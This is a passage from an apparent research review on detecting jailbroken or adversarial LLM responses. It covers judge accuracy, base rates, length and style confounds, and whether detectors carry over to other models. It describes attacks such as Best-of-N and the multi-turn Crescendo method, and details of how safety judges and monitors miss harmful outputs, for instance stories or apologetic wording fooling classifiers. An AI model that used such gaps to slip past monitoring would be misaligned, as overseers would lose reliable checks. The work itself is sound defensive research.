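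A harmless prompt can also lead to a harmful response. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators separately rate the severity of 1,250 prompts and of the responses that GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 gave to them. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases and more severe in 40 cases (3.2%). The prompt was safe in 32 of those 40, though 29 of the 32 responses were at the lowest level of harm. A monitor that checked responses only after harmful prompts would have missed all 32, and only 13% of the responses it checked would have been harmful. These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the annotators had written the prompts to cover a range of severity.

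Recognising harm in a response can be difficult. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the texts against written rules, its F1 for harmful content was 0.866 on prompts and 0.312 on responses. Harmful responses were rarer, which lowers precision, but recall also fell from 92% to 48%. Most of GPT-5's errors on responses involved educational explanations or words that sounded dangerous out of context.

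### Reconstructing the prompt

Forums, outside auditors and researchers who have logs with the prompts removed often can't get the prompt, but they could try to reconstruct it from the response. Two recent methods do something like this to distinguish machine-written text from human writing, so their results are only indirect evidence about adversarial responses.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *IPAD*, fine-tuned a language model to predict, from a text, the prompt most likely to have produced it. A second fine-tuned model then estimates the probability, p₁, that a language model given this prompt would write the text. Next, GPT-3.5 writes a new text from the predicted prompt, and a third fine-tuned model estimates the probability, p₂, that the original and the new text come from similar prompts. IPAD combines the two estimates:

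p = 0.45 × p₁ + 0.55 × p₂

It classifies the text as machine-written if p is above 0.54. For example, a p₁ of 0.9 and a p₂ of 0.3 give a p of 0.57, just above the threshold. A reviewer can inspect the predicted prompt and the new text, which makes the verdict easier to check than a score alone.

On four kinds of text from outside its training data, IPAD's average ROC-AUC was 0.99, against 0.86 for the best alternative. On texts altered to evade detection, it was 0.97 against 0.92. The first comparison favours IPAD, because the alternative, Binoculars, requires no training, while Chen and colleagues trained IPAD on labelled human and machine texts. The same kind of fine-tuning worked poorly when the model received only the text or only the predicted prompt, which is better evidence that reconstruction helps.

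EchoPrompt doesn't try to recover the actual prompt. In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) place the same general introduction before every text, stating that an AI assistant wrote what follows at a user's request. They then compare two versions of a language model: one trained to follow instructions, which reads the introduction, and the base model it came from, which doesn't. With c for the introduction and n for the number of tokens, the score is:

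score = 1/(n − 1) × Σ [ ln P_inst(xₜ | c, x₁…xₜ₋₁) − ln P_base(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ]

The sum runs from the second token to the last. If the instruction-tuned model gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the base model gives it 0.20, the token contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the instruction-tuned model gives it 0.18 instead, the token contributes about −0.11. Subtracting the base model's log-probability keeps common words from raising the score just because they are easy to predict.

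With models from the Llama 3 family, EchoPrompt had an average ROC-AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.949 for the best alternative that needs no training. The gap was larger at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, where EchoPrompt detected 81.9% of the machine-written texts and the alternative detected 73.1%.

Neither method has shown a similar gain on adversarial responses. EchoPrompt detects whether a text reads like an assistant's answer, but jailbroken answers, refusals and honest advice are all assistants' answers, so the introduction could raise the likelihood of all three.

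IPAD's prediction is more specific, but the most likely prompt will often be an ordinary one. Given the airline assistant's reply, IPAD would probably produce a customer's question about vouchers and miss the operator's instruction to promote them. The prediction also depends only on the response and what the model learned in training. Every copy of "The second option suits you better" leads to the same prediction, so the chance that a given copy came from an attack remains 14%.

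A reconstructed prompt might still help a real detector use the information in the response. Given lock-picking instructions, the model could infer a request to break into a house, and an existing prompt classifier could flag that request. However, the model would infer the same request from a refusal that says "I can't explain how to pick your neighbour's lock", and the classifier would wrongly flag it. Researchers would have to train one detector three times on the same adversarial and ordinary responses, once with no prompt, once with the reconstructed prompt and once with the real one, to find out whether the benefit outweighs such errors.

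## What the reported scores measure

Like any comparison of detectors, that experiment would need a label for every response. A detector's score measures how well its output matches those labels on one set of responses. If the labels are poor or the set is unusual, the scores can rank detectors in the wrong order, whatever features the detectors use.

### Who supplies the labels

The judge that needs the least compute is a refusal-phrase rule. It checks how a response begins and counts the attack as successful if it finds no stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep detergent away from them. The warning contains no stock refusal phrase, so the rule wrongly counts it as a jailbreak.

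A classifier judge is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Llama Guard detects unsafe content in general, while the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark takes a description of one harmful behaviour and classifies whether the response is an instance of it. The two tasks can give the same response different labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a response can be toxic without answering the request, and that a dangerous answer can use neutral language.

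A language-model judge is a general model with grading instructions. Some judges give a single overall verdict. StrongREJECT instead checks for a refusal first, then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. In another example from Davis and colleagues, the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices. The reply began with "Certainly" and then explained how to investigate a hacked wallet, and a language-model judge counted it as a jailbreak.

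Researchers usually compute all of these scores against human labels. They often have three people label each response after seeing its prompt, and take the majority label.

### How well judges agree with people

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, ran an early comparison. Three experts labelled 200 prompt-response pairs, with about 95% agreement. The researchers added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones and tested six judges on all 300:

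| Judge | Agreement with the human labels | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Since 190 of the 300 responses were harmless, a judge that always answered "harmless" would have reached 63.3% accuracy, well above the refusal-phrase rule. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a more recent test in which a keyword judge agreed with three experts on 62% of 100 responses. The judge's error rates imply that 62 of those responses were failed attacks, so always answering "failed" would have matched the experts just as often.

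Newer judges do better on typical test sets. Mu compared six judges on 400 responses, counting partial success as success. JADES matched the human labels on 92.3%, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. On a second set of 330 responses, which excludes refusals, JADES reached 95.2%. The developers of JADES built the first set but not the second, so its lead doesn't depend on their own data. In *GuidedBench* (2025), three language models matched two experts' labels on 88.5% to 97.1% of 700 responses, while the experts agreed with each other on 93.4%. On material like this, the best judges agree with an expert about as often as another expert would.

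Scores are much lower on harder material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them only slightly better than chance. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge, JailJudge, had a ROC-AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. But the human raters saw only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that are easy to judge. The near-chance results therefore describe performance on doubtful cases, not a judge's overall accuracy. The paper also contradicts itself on how many of the flagged responses were really harmful. It gives 1,437 of 6,642, which is 22%, but prints 78%.

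Some attacks produce many doubtful cases. Best-of-N varies a prompt, samples up to 10,000 responses and keeps one that a judge rates as harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless responses, 10,000 harmless samples would yield about ten false successes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterwards. A detector trained on false successes would learn to repeat the judge's mistakes.

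Agreement figures therefore depend on both the judge and the test set. The HarmBench classifier scored 78.3% in JailbreakBench, 88.3% in Mu's first test, and 82% and 90% in two settings of *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026). On the doubtful responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it fell to 45% for direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B.

Label errors also vary with the generator. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, measured agreement between a judge and one human rater with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, the model that attacks broke most often, and 0.91 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Each figure is based on only about 80 responses, but across twelve models, kappa fell as attack success rose (correlation −0.96). The same detector could score lower on a small model's responses simply because their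 labels contain more errors. *MultiBreak* (2026) also reports that agreement depends on the model under attack, and that two judges' attack success rates for the same two models differed by about 30%.

Davis and colleagues found the largest variation. They kept the grading instructions fixed and changed only the language model that applied them, and the reported success rate for one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. They reduced the range to 12 percentage points by having the model reconstruct the request from the response and then compare the reconstruction with similar decoy requests, but this method missed more jailbreaks.

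Human labels have limits too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an automated grader judged each response five times. On the 341 responses where its verdicts differed, it agreed with a human annotator no more often than chance. The annotator later relabelled 124 responses and gave 93% of them the same label as before. No detector can score close to 100% on responses like these, because the reference labels aren't stable.

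### Labels that a word count can reproduce

If a refusal-phrase rule labels both the training and test data, a TF-IDF detector can reproduce most of the labels using only large negative weights on "sorry" and "can't". It will score very well even though it has learned nothing about harm beyond that rule.

The JailbreakBench figures show how misleading this can be. A detector that copied the rule perfectly would have a ROC-AUC of 1.00 against the rule's own labels. Against the human labels, it would catch 90.9% of the harmful responses and flag 64.2% of the harmless ones. For a detector that answers only yes or no, ROC-AUC is the average of recall and the share of harmless responses it leaves alone:

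ROC-AUC = (0.909 + 0.358) / 2 ≈ 0.63

Rule-based labels also lower the scores of better detectors. A contextual encoder that correctly classified the detergent warning as harmless would be marked wrong, because the rule had labelled the warning a jailbreak. Any detector trained on such labels, as Luo and Gowda's was, needs to be tested against human labels before its score can count as evidence about harm.

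Language-model judges can introduce the same circularity less obviously. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges in *Safer or Luckier?* and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences about which response was safer by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced the effect but didn't remove it. If a judge with this bias supplies the labels, a negative weight on "sorry" improves a detector's score even when the apology precedes dangerous instructions.

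Style has a similar effect on classifier judges. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 JailbreakBench responses, 50 of them harmful, as stories. A human annotator gave the stories the same labels as the originals. But the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the harmful stories (36%), compared with 6 of the harmful originals (12%), and WildGuard missed 6 (12%), compared with 1 (2%).

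JailbreakBench guards against the problem by barring submitted attacks and defences from using its own judge. The same separation would help with detectors. A language-model judge can label the training data cheaply, but people should label the test data.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Test sets often contain about as many adversarial responses as ordinary ones. In real traffic, the base rate (the share of responses that are adversarial) may be far lower. Take a detector that catches 90% of adversarial responses and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. With r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and π for the base rate, its precision is:

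precision = r × π / ( r × π + f × (1 − π) )

For 100,000 responses, this gives:

| Base rate | Adversarial responses | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

If 0.1% of responses were adversarial, a reviewer would read about 56 flagged responses for every adversarial one. For half the flagged responses to be adversarial at the same recall, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

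ROC-AUC is the same in all three rows because it depends only on recall, the share of adversarial responses the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary responses it flags. Neither rate depends on how common adversarial responses are. If the detector gave only yes-or-no answers, its ROC-AUC would be 0.925 at any base rate.

PR-AUC changes with the base rate, which makes it more informative about alarms but harder to compare between studies. A PR-AUC of 0.38 is below chance if half the responses are adversarial, nearly twice chance at a base rate of 20% and 380 times chance at 0.1%. Accuracy also depends on the base rate. In Mu's second test set, only 73 of 330 attacks succeeded, so always answering "failed" would have been 77.9% accurate. JailbreakBench's grading prompt, which Mu ran on a different language model from the original, was 85.5% accurate, but more than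 a third of the successes it reported were false.

Labelling errors also distort the scores more when adversarial responses are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are adversarial and a judge has the error rates of Llama 3 70B in JailbreakBench. It correctly labels 189 of the 200 but also mislabels about 1,137 ordinary responses as adversarial. A perfect detector flags only the true 200, so its recall measured against these labels is only 14%. The judge would probably make fewer errors on ordinary traffic, because JailbreakBench included harmless examples that look harmful. But even if it mislabelled only 1% of ordinary responses, the perfect detector's measured recall would be 66%, and a detector that copied the judge's errors would score higher.

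Confirming a low false-alarm rate requires a large test. If a detector flags none of n ordinary responses, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 ordinary responses with no false alarms. Eiras and colleagues' subset has 50 harmless responses, so each false alarm raises the measured rate by two percentage points.

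### Leaks between classes and folds

A detector can also score well by recognising something that accompanies the label in the test data, most commonly topic. The remedy is to match topics across the classes. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business model with a question about businesses that have misused donations. Matching works best when both classes contain answers to the same question, as in Kadadekar's test, which also used prompt-only classifiers as a check.

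Even when topics match, answers to the same question can end up in both the training and test folds, as may have happened with Ergün and Onan's random folds. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all answers to a question or its paraphrases on the same side of the split. The developer should also compute the TF-IDF vocabulary and word rarities from the training data alone.

Length separates the classes because refusals tend to be short. A cap on response length can add another clue. JailbreakBench's software caps responses at 150 tokens by default, so a long compliant answer may stop mid-sentence while a refusal ends with a full stop. A classifier that uses only length shows how much of a detector's score length could explain. If that classifier does well, researchers can compare detectors within groups of responses of similar length.

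Formatting often identifies the generator. In Pal's study, some models sampled words at random with different settings, while another always chose the most likely word. If most of the adversarial responses came from one model and most of the ordinary ones from another, a detector could learn to recognise the model. Every generator should therefore contribute to both classes under the same settings. A baseline that uses only lists, headings and punctuation then measures how well the remaining formatting differences separate the classes. Rewriting both classes in one style, with the method of Eiras and colleagues, tests whether a detector depends on those differences.

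### A near-perfect score that came from length

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, traced a near-perfect score to this kind of confound. Ozmen and Majumdar studied Crescendo, an attack in which one language model leads another toward a forbidden goal over several turns, each consisting of a message and a reply. They ran 7,525 attacks of up to eight turns against four models and stopped each attack as soon as a language-model judge rated it successful. The success rate was 69.6%.

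Ozmen and Majumdar converted each message into a vector, once with TF-IDF and once with a Qwen semantic embedding model, so each conversation became a path through the vector space. They trained logistic regression and gradient boosting classifiers to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones by the shape of the path. The ROC-AUC was 0.991 for every combination of encoder and classifier.

But failed attacks always ran for eight turns, whereas successful ones took 3.3 on average. Removing the number of turns from the features made almost no difference, because the length of the path contains the same information. With vᵢ for the vector of message i, it is:

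L = Σ ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖

If the distance between consecutive messages is always 1, a three-turn conversation (six messages) has a path length of 5, and an eight-turn conversation (16 messages) has a path length of 15.

Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to six. This left 2,926 conversations, 21.9% of them successful attacks. The ROC-AUC fell to between 0.680 and 0.700 with TF-IDF and between 0.653 and 0.672 with the semantic encoder. The gap between the encoders was about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so they concluded that the choice of encoder made no meaningful difference.

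To estimate the share due to length, they assumed that each class follows a bell curve and that length and shape are independent within each class. A ROC-AUC then corresponds to a distance between the classes in standard deviations:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(ROC-AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is 3.35 for a score of 0.991 and 0.74 for a score of 0.700. Since independent contributions add as squares, length accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²) / 3.35², or about 95% of the squared distance. This is a rough estimate because the two scores come from different samples. The six-turn minimum removed almost nine in ten successful attacks, leaving only the slow ones.

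Some confounds may remain. For example, an attack that succeeded on the sixth turn still ends with the harmful reply. When Ozmen and Majumdar also removed that turn, the ROC-AUC of logistic regression with TF-IDF fell only from 0.70 to 0.67. With just the first two turns, ROC-AUC was 0.61, and PR-AUC was 0.30 against a chance level of 0.219. They equalised the number of turns but not the length of the messages, and they ran two attacks per objective without reporting a split grouped by objective. Part of this weak, above-chance signal could therefore come from message length or from objectives shared between the training and test sets.

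The study provides only indirect evidence about response-only detectors, because its classifiers also used the attacker's messages and its data contained no ordinary conversations. The tie between encoders does not show that word counts match semantic embeddings in general, because Ozmen and Majumdar reduced both kinds of vector to summaries of the path before classification, which discards most of what each encoder records about the content.

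### A minimum design for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of lexical, contrastive and contextual detectors would use questions that each have both adversarial and ordinary responses, from several generators with the same settings. The ordinary class should include refusals and helpful answers on the same subjects, so that a detector can't infer the label from an apology or a topic word alone. Three people would label every test response after reading its prompt, which the detectors would never receive. The researchers would report the raters' agreement and give separate scores for responses the raters disagreed on.

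All answers to a question would go into the same set, whether training, tuning or test. Every detector would receive the same text, with stop words left in, and would be tuned over a similar number of settings. Encoders with a short input limit would process long responses in pieces.

Four detectors are enough to isolate the effect of the features. Each would be a logistic regression with a different input: TF-IDF, the output of a frozen contextual encoder, the output of the same encoder after ordinary fine-tuning, or its output after fine-tuning with an added contrastive loss. The difference in score between the last two would measure the effect of the contrastive loss alone. Baselines that use only length, only formatting or only the prompt would show how much of each score is unrelated to the features under test.

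The results should include ROC-AUC, PR-AUC with the base rate, and recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with thresholds chosen on the tuning data. Readers can calculate precision for their own base rate from recall and the measured false-alarm rate. Fine-tuned detectors need several training runs because their scores can vary widely between runs. Margins of error should come from resampling whole questions rather than single responses, since ten answers to one question provide much less independent evidence than one answer to each of ten questions.

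## Whether detectors carry over to other language models

A forum cannot control which language models its users paste text from, and a business can quickly replace the model behind its assistant. A response-only detector therefore has to classify text from models that were absent from its training data. The most direct test is to train the detector on one model's responses and measure its ROC-AUC on another's.

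Luo and Gowda tested whether detectors of harmful responses carry over to other language models when the detectors don't see the prompts. This appears to be the only published result of its kind for jailbreaks, and it comes from four small models.

### Four small generators

The requests came from JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The oldest generator, distilgpt2, is a compressed version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters that was not trained to follow instructions or refuse. The others were two chat models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a model from Google's Gemma family. The smaller Qwen model and distilgpt2 gave harmful answers more often than the other two.

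JailbreakBench lists harmful goals rather than finished attacks, and Luo and Gowda don't describe turning them into attacks. So a "successful jailbreak" in this study may be a harmful answer to a plainly worded request.

Each model wrote between one and five responses per prompt. A prompt counted as a success if the rule-based judges marked any of its responses unsafe. If a single response is harmful with probability q, the chance of at least one harmful response among k is:

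P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 10%, this gives 10% for one response, 27% for three and 41% for five. The measured success rates also rose with more samples. Most of the increase came by about the third response, so Luo and Gowda recommend sampling three responses per prompt when auditing a model.

As with Best-of-N attacks, repeated sampling gives the judges more chances to mark a safe response as unsafe, so some of the measured increase could come from labelling errors.

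The main detector was a logistic regression on TF-IDF values. Luo and Gowda compared it with a simplified version of NegBLEURT Forest, which looks for inconsistencies between a model's answers to the same prompt. The simplified version caught more of the harmful outputs, but its precision was low because it raised many false alarms. Harmless answers also vary from one sample to the next, especially when a question has many good answers.

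### Transfer between the four models

The table gives the ROC-AUC of the TF-IDF detector with three responses per prompt. The last two rows show its performance when the training and test responses came from the same model.

| Trained on | Tested on | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.95 |
| distilgpt2 | Gemma | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma | 0.52 |
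| distilgpt2 | distilgpt2 | 0.702 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.670 |

The detector trained on distilgpt2 scored between 0.62 and 0.82 on the other models. Luo and Gowda conclude that related models share wording a detector can use, and that responses from weakly aligned models, which have had little training to refuse harmful requests, contain more explicit cues that carry over to other models.

The results on Gemma are too unstable to support much of this. Gemma had only four successes, and its ROC-AUC is the average share of unsuccessful cases that each success outscores. If one success moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the ROC-AUC would fall by 0.25, and the gap between 0.82 and 0.52 is only slightly larger. In the opposite direction, the detector trained on Gemma had at most four positive examples, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.52 is weak evidence about whether transfer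 is symmetrical.

Oddly, some detectors also did better on another model than on their own. The one trained on distilgpt2 scored 0.82 on Gemma, while the one trained on Gemma scored 0.67. Chance could explain this, but so could shared prompts. All four models answered the same requests, and Luo and Gowda don't report keeping the test prompts out of training when they switched generators. If both Qwen models gave harmful answers to the same few requests, a detector could learn the subjects of those requests from the smaller model's answers and recognise them in the larger model's answers.

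Similar refusal wording could also explain the 0.95. Two chat models from one family probably refuse in nearly the same words, so a detector that had learned Qwen's usual apology could reproduce many of the refusal judge's labels for either model. Such a detector would still be useful for monitoring Qwen models, but its score would be much weaker evidence that it detects harm.

### What the detector learned

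The feature weights show that this detector strongly associated the style of tutorials with successful jailbreaks. None of the 50 strongest signs of a successful jailbreak named anything harmful, and 16 were procedural phrases such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". The signs of an unsuccessful one included "can not" and "unfortunately", but also "therefore", "thus", "conclusion" and "references", which suggest an academic essay. Another influential feature, "url_0", was probably a placeholder left over from data preparation.

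With these weights, the detector raised a false alarm on a refusal. A model asked for help with a threatening message declined and then offered support, introducing it with "here are some resources". The detector gave this response a high score because it was laid out like a set of instructions.

Luo and Gowda found at least one of four typical phrases in only 3 of distilgpt2's 16 successful outputs. Such phrases were also uncommon in Gemma's successful outputs, appearing in only one in four. With only 16 positive examples, a detector can still give a large weight to a phrase that occurs in three of them, because a few coincidences are enough to make it look reliable. Whether such phrases are useful depends on how often they also appear in unsuccessful outputs, which the study doesn't report.

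Even some of the correct alarms are doubtful. Luo and Gowda give an example of a confident true positive that begins, "Make a list of specific steps to make and distribute counterfeit money". This reads more like a request than an answer. A model with no instruction training could easily continue a prompt with another request, and a rule based on instruction-like text might label that request harmful.

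### Whether safer models are harder to monitor

Luo and Gowda argue that as alignment makes a model safer, its harmful outputs become harder to detect because they are rarer and less typical. Their main evidence is that PR-AUC fell from 0.180 on distilgpt2 to 0.051 on Gemma.

But the chance level of PR-AUC fell too. Gemma's four successes were about 2% of its test items, which implies about 200 items, the number of prompts in JailbreakBench. The study doesn't report a percentage for distilgpt2, but 16 successes among 200 items would be 8%.

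| | distilgpt2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 16 | 4 |
| Chance level of PR-AUC | 0.08 (estimate) | 0.02 |
| PR-AUC | 0.180 | 0.051 |
| PR-AUC divided by chance | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Relative to chance, the detector did about equally well on both models. But if distilgpt2's test set had contained only the 100 harmful requests, chance would have been 0.16 and the detector's PR-AUC barely above it, so Gemma would have been the easier model to monitor.

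The ROC-AUC values, which don't depend on the base rate, differ by only 0.03. Gemma's value of 0.670 is based on four positives among 200 items, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.29 by a standard approximation. The margin for distilgpt2 is about ±0.15. The study therefore can't show whether alignment makes harmful responses less distinctive.

The claim is still partly correct. When harmful responses are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, and collecting training data takes more prompts. At a success rate of 2%, collecting 200 positive examples takes about 10,000 prompts. However, both problems come from the number of harmful responses, and more sampling would solve the shortage of training data.

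A fair test would give copies of one base model different amounts of safety training, then compare detectors on equal numbers of harmful responses from each copy. distilgpt2 and Gemma differ in size, age and general ability as well as in alignment, so even a large difference in detector performance between them could have several causes.

### Recognising the author instead of the attack

If a detector's training data comes from several generators, recognising the author can raise its score considerably. Suppose a developer pooled 200 test items from distilgpt2, 16 of them successes, with 200 from Gemma, four of them successes. A detector that recognised only distilgpt2's style, and gave all its text the same higher score, would do better than chance because 80% of the successes came from that model. Of the 380 unsuccessful items, 51.6% came from Gemma and 48.4% from distilgpt2. Counting ties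 as half, this gives:

ROC-AUC = 0.8 × 0.516 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.484 + 0.2 × 0.516) ≈ 0.66

The first term covers pairs in which the success came from distilgpt2 and the other item from Gemma. The detector ranks these pairs correctly. The second term covers pairs from the same model, which the detector can't separate. The result is close to Luo and Gowda's scores within single models. They trained each detector on one generator, so their detectors couldn't use this shortcut, but a detector trained on a pooled dataset could.

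It is often easy to tell which language model wrote a response. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had eight models from different families answer 799 ordinary prompts at the same settings. They then trained logistic regressions to predict which model wrote each response, keeping all answers to a prompt in the same fold. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

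To find out which cues mattered, they repeated the test on altered text. One version removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation. In another, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the whole response before the same clean-up. The table gives accuracy:

| Features | Original text | Surface cues removed | Paraphrased, surface cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52.4% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
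| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 49.6% | 41.8% |
| TF-IDF of words and character sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% | 53.9% |
| General text embedding | 66.0% | 50.9% | 41.9% |
| All of these combined | 81.4% | 67.0% | 55.9% |

TF-IDF was the best single feature set for identifying the author, and adding the other three improved accuracy on the original text by only 1.3 points. TF-IDF features therefore give a lexical detector a lot of information about the generator. Embeddings contain less of this information, but neither embedding nor paraphrasing the text removes it entirely. TF-IDF still identified more than half of the authors in the most heavily altered text.

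Related models are usually harder to tell apart. With all the features, the classifier distinguished the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 with 62.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This fits the strong transfer between the two Qwen2.5 models. But accuracy was 75.0% for the 14-billion and 32-billion versions of Qwen3, and 94.4% for two releases of Mistral Small, so models that share a name can still write differently. Updating a model may therefore change its style enough to affect a detector trained on the old version.

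The type of task also affects how easily text can be attributed to a model. When Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, it identified the model with 95.3% accuracy for arguments and advice but only 35.9% for rewriting a supplied passage, a task that leaves a model less freedom. Sales assistants mostly give advice, so their text may be particularly easy to attribute. However, the prompts included no attacks, and the classifier always chose from a fixed list of known models. The study shows that responses contain information about which model wrote them, but it does not show that safety detectors use this information.

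A generator's style can also cause trouble without affecting ROC-AUC. If a new model writes "here are" in nearly every answer, the detector's score z rises by roughly the same amount c for all of them:

z_new = z + c

The ranking and the ROC-AUC stay the same. But with a c of 0.8, an ordinary response that scored −0.5 (a probability of 0.38) would move to 0.3 (a probability of 0.57), causing a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5. A transfer test should therefore report the false-alarm rate at the old threshold as well as ROC-AUC.

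### Evidence from detectors of machine-written text

Researchers have tested detectors that distinguish machine writing from human writing on new language models much more thoroughly than they have tested detectors of adversarial responses, but those results are only indirect evidence of whether adversarial-response detectors carry over.

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) fine-tuned encoders on length-matched human and ChatGPT answers from HC3, a question-and-answer collection. Five open-weight models whose answers were not in the training data then each wrote 200 answers to questions from HC3 and 200 to questions from ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

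On HC3 questions, RoBERTa's ROC-AUC was between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five new generators. On ELI5 questions, DeBERTa's was between 0.499 and 0.607, little better than chance. Baidya and colleagues conclude that a change of subject area hurts detectors more than a change of generator.

For answers by Qwen2.5 1.5B, DeBERTa scored 0.923 on HC3 questions, and RoBERTa scored 0.858 on ELI5 questions. These two results alone can't establish whether detectors carry over to other language models, because they come from different encoders. RoBERTa lost some accuracy on the new questions but did not collapse as DeBERTa did.

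The choice of generator also seems to have mattered within ELI5. In a separate test with answers from Mistral 7B, the same kind of DeBERTa detector scored 0.876. The subject area was not entirely new either, since the ELI5 forum supplied 16,153 of the 23,363 question pairs in HC3. Differences between the two datasets in text preparation or the length of the models' answers may have contributed to the sharp drop.

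DeBERTa's result on the Mistral answers also illustrates the threshold problem. Its ROC-AUC of 0.876 means it usually scored machine text above human text. But it gave the human answers an average score of 0.85, so at the usual threshold it flagged most of them as machine-written and its accuracy was only 57.3%. An operator who checked only the ROC-AUC would have missed this.

Detectors using frozen embeddings lost more performance when the generator changed. Baidya and colleagues trained support vector machines on vectors from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The one trained on text from Llama 2 13B had a ROC-AUC of 0.992 on new text from the same model but 0.818 on text from Llama 3.1 8B. Another, trained on text from Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.941 on text from Qwen2.5 1.5B. Here too, a shared model family did not reliably predict how well a detector would transfer.

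Accuracy also varies among newer models. The detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026), which analyses how sentences follow one another, reached 89.45% accuracy on text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92.26% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but 68.85% on GPT-5. It wrongly flagged 0.66% of human texts. If half of the test texts were human, it missed about 62% of the GPT-5 texts.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a support vector machine missed 23.25% of texts by GPT-5.2, while a random forest trained on a different dataset missed 3.42%. On texts by Gemini, the random forest missed more than the support vector machine. These tests contained only machine-written text, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

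Safety classifiers have a similar problem when they judge responses together with their prompts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to 6,795 harmful queries and measured how often this changed a guard model's verdict on the same response. Responses from Gemma 7B produced the fewest changes with Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most with gpt-oss-20B. No generator's responses were easy for every guard.

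Training a detector on responses from several language models may help it carry over to others. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the accuracy of guard models depended on which model had written the response. Guards such as WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers, which were trained on responses from a more diverse set of models, generalised better than those trained on one source. The guards also differed in their underlying models and training labels, so diversity may not explain all of the advantage.

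### Manipulative replies from unseen families

The most encouraging direct evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained detectors on replies from nine open-weight models and tested them on replies to new scenarios, including some from GPT and Gemini models absent from training. The detectors received only the reply and had to distinguish sales pushes that exploit a customer's disclosed situation from other sales pushes.

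The training and test sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative replies for every combination of model, scenario and disclosed situation. Recognising the author therefore couldn't help a detector. The table gives ROC-AUC:

| Family | In the training data? | TF-IDF with logistic regression | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | yes | 0.690 | 0.830 | 0.834 |
| OLMo 2 | yes | 0.689 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
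| Qwen3 | yes | 0.690 | 0.870 | 0.874 |
| GPT | no | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.881 |
| Gemini | no | 0.699 | 0.887 | 0.891 |

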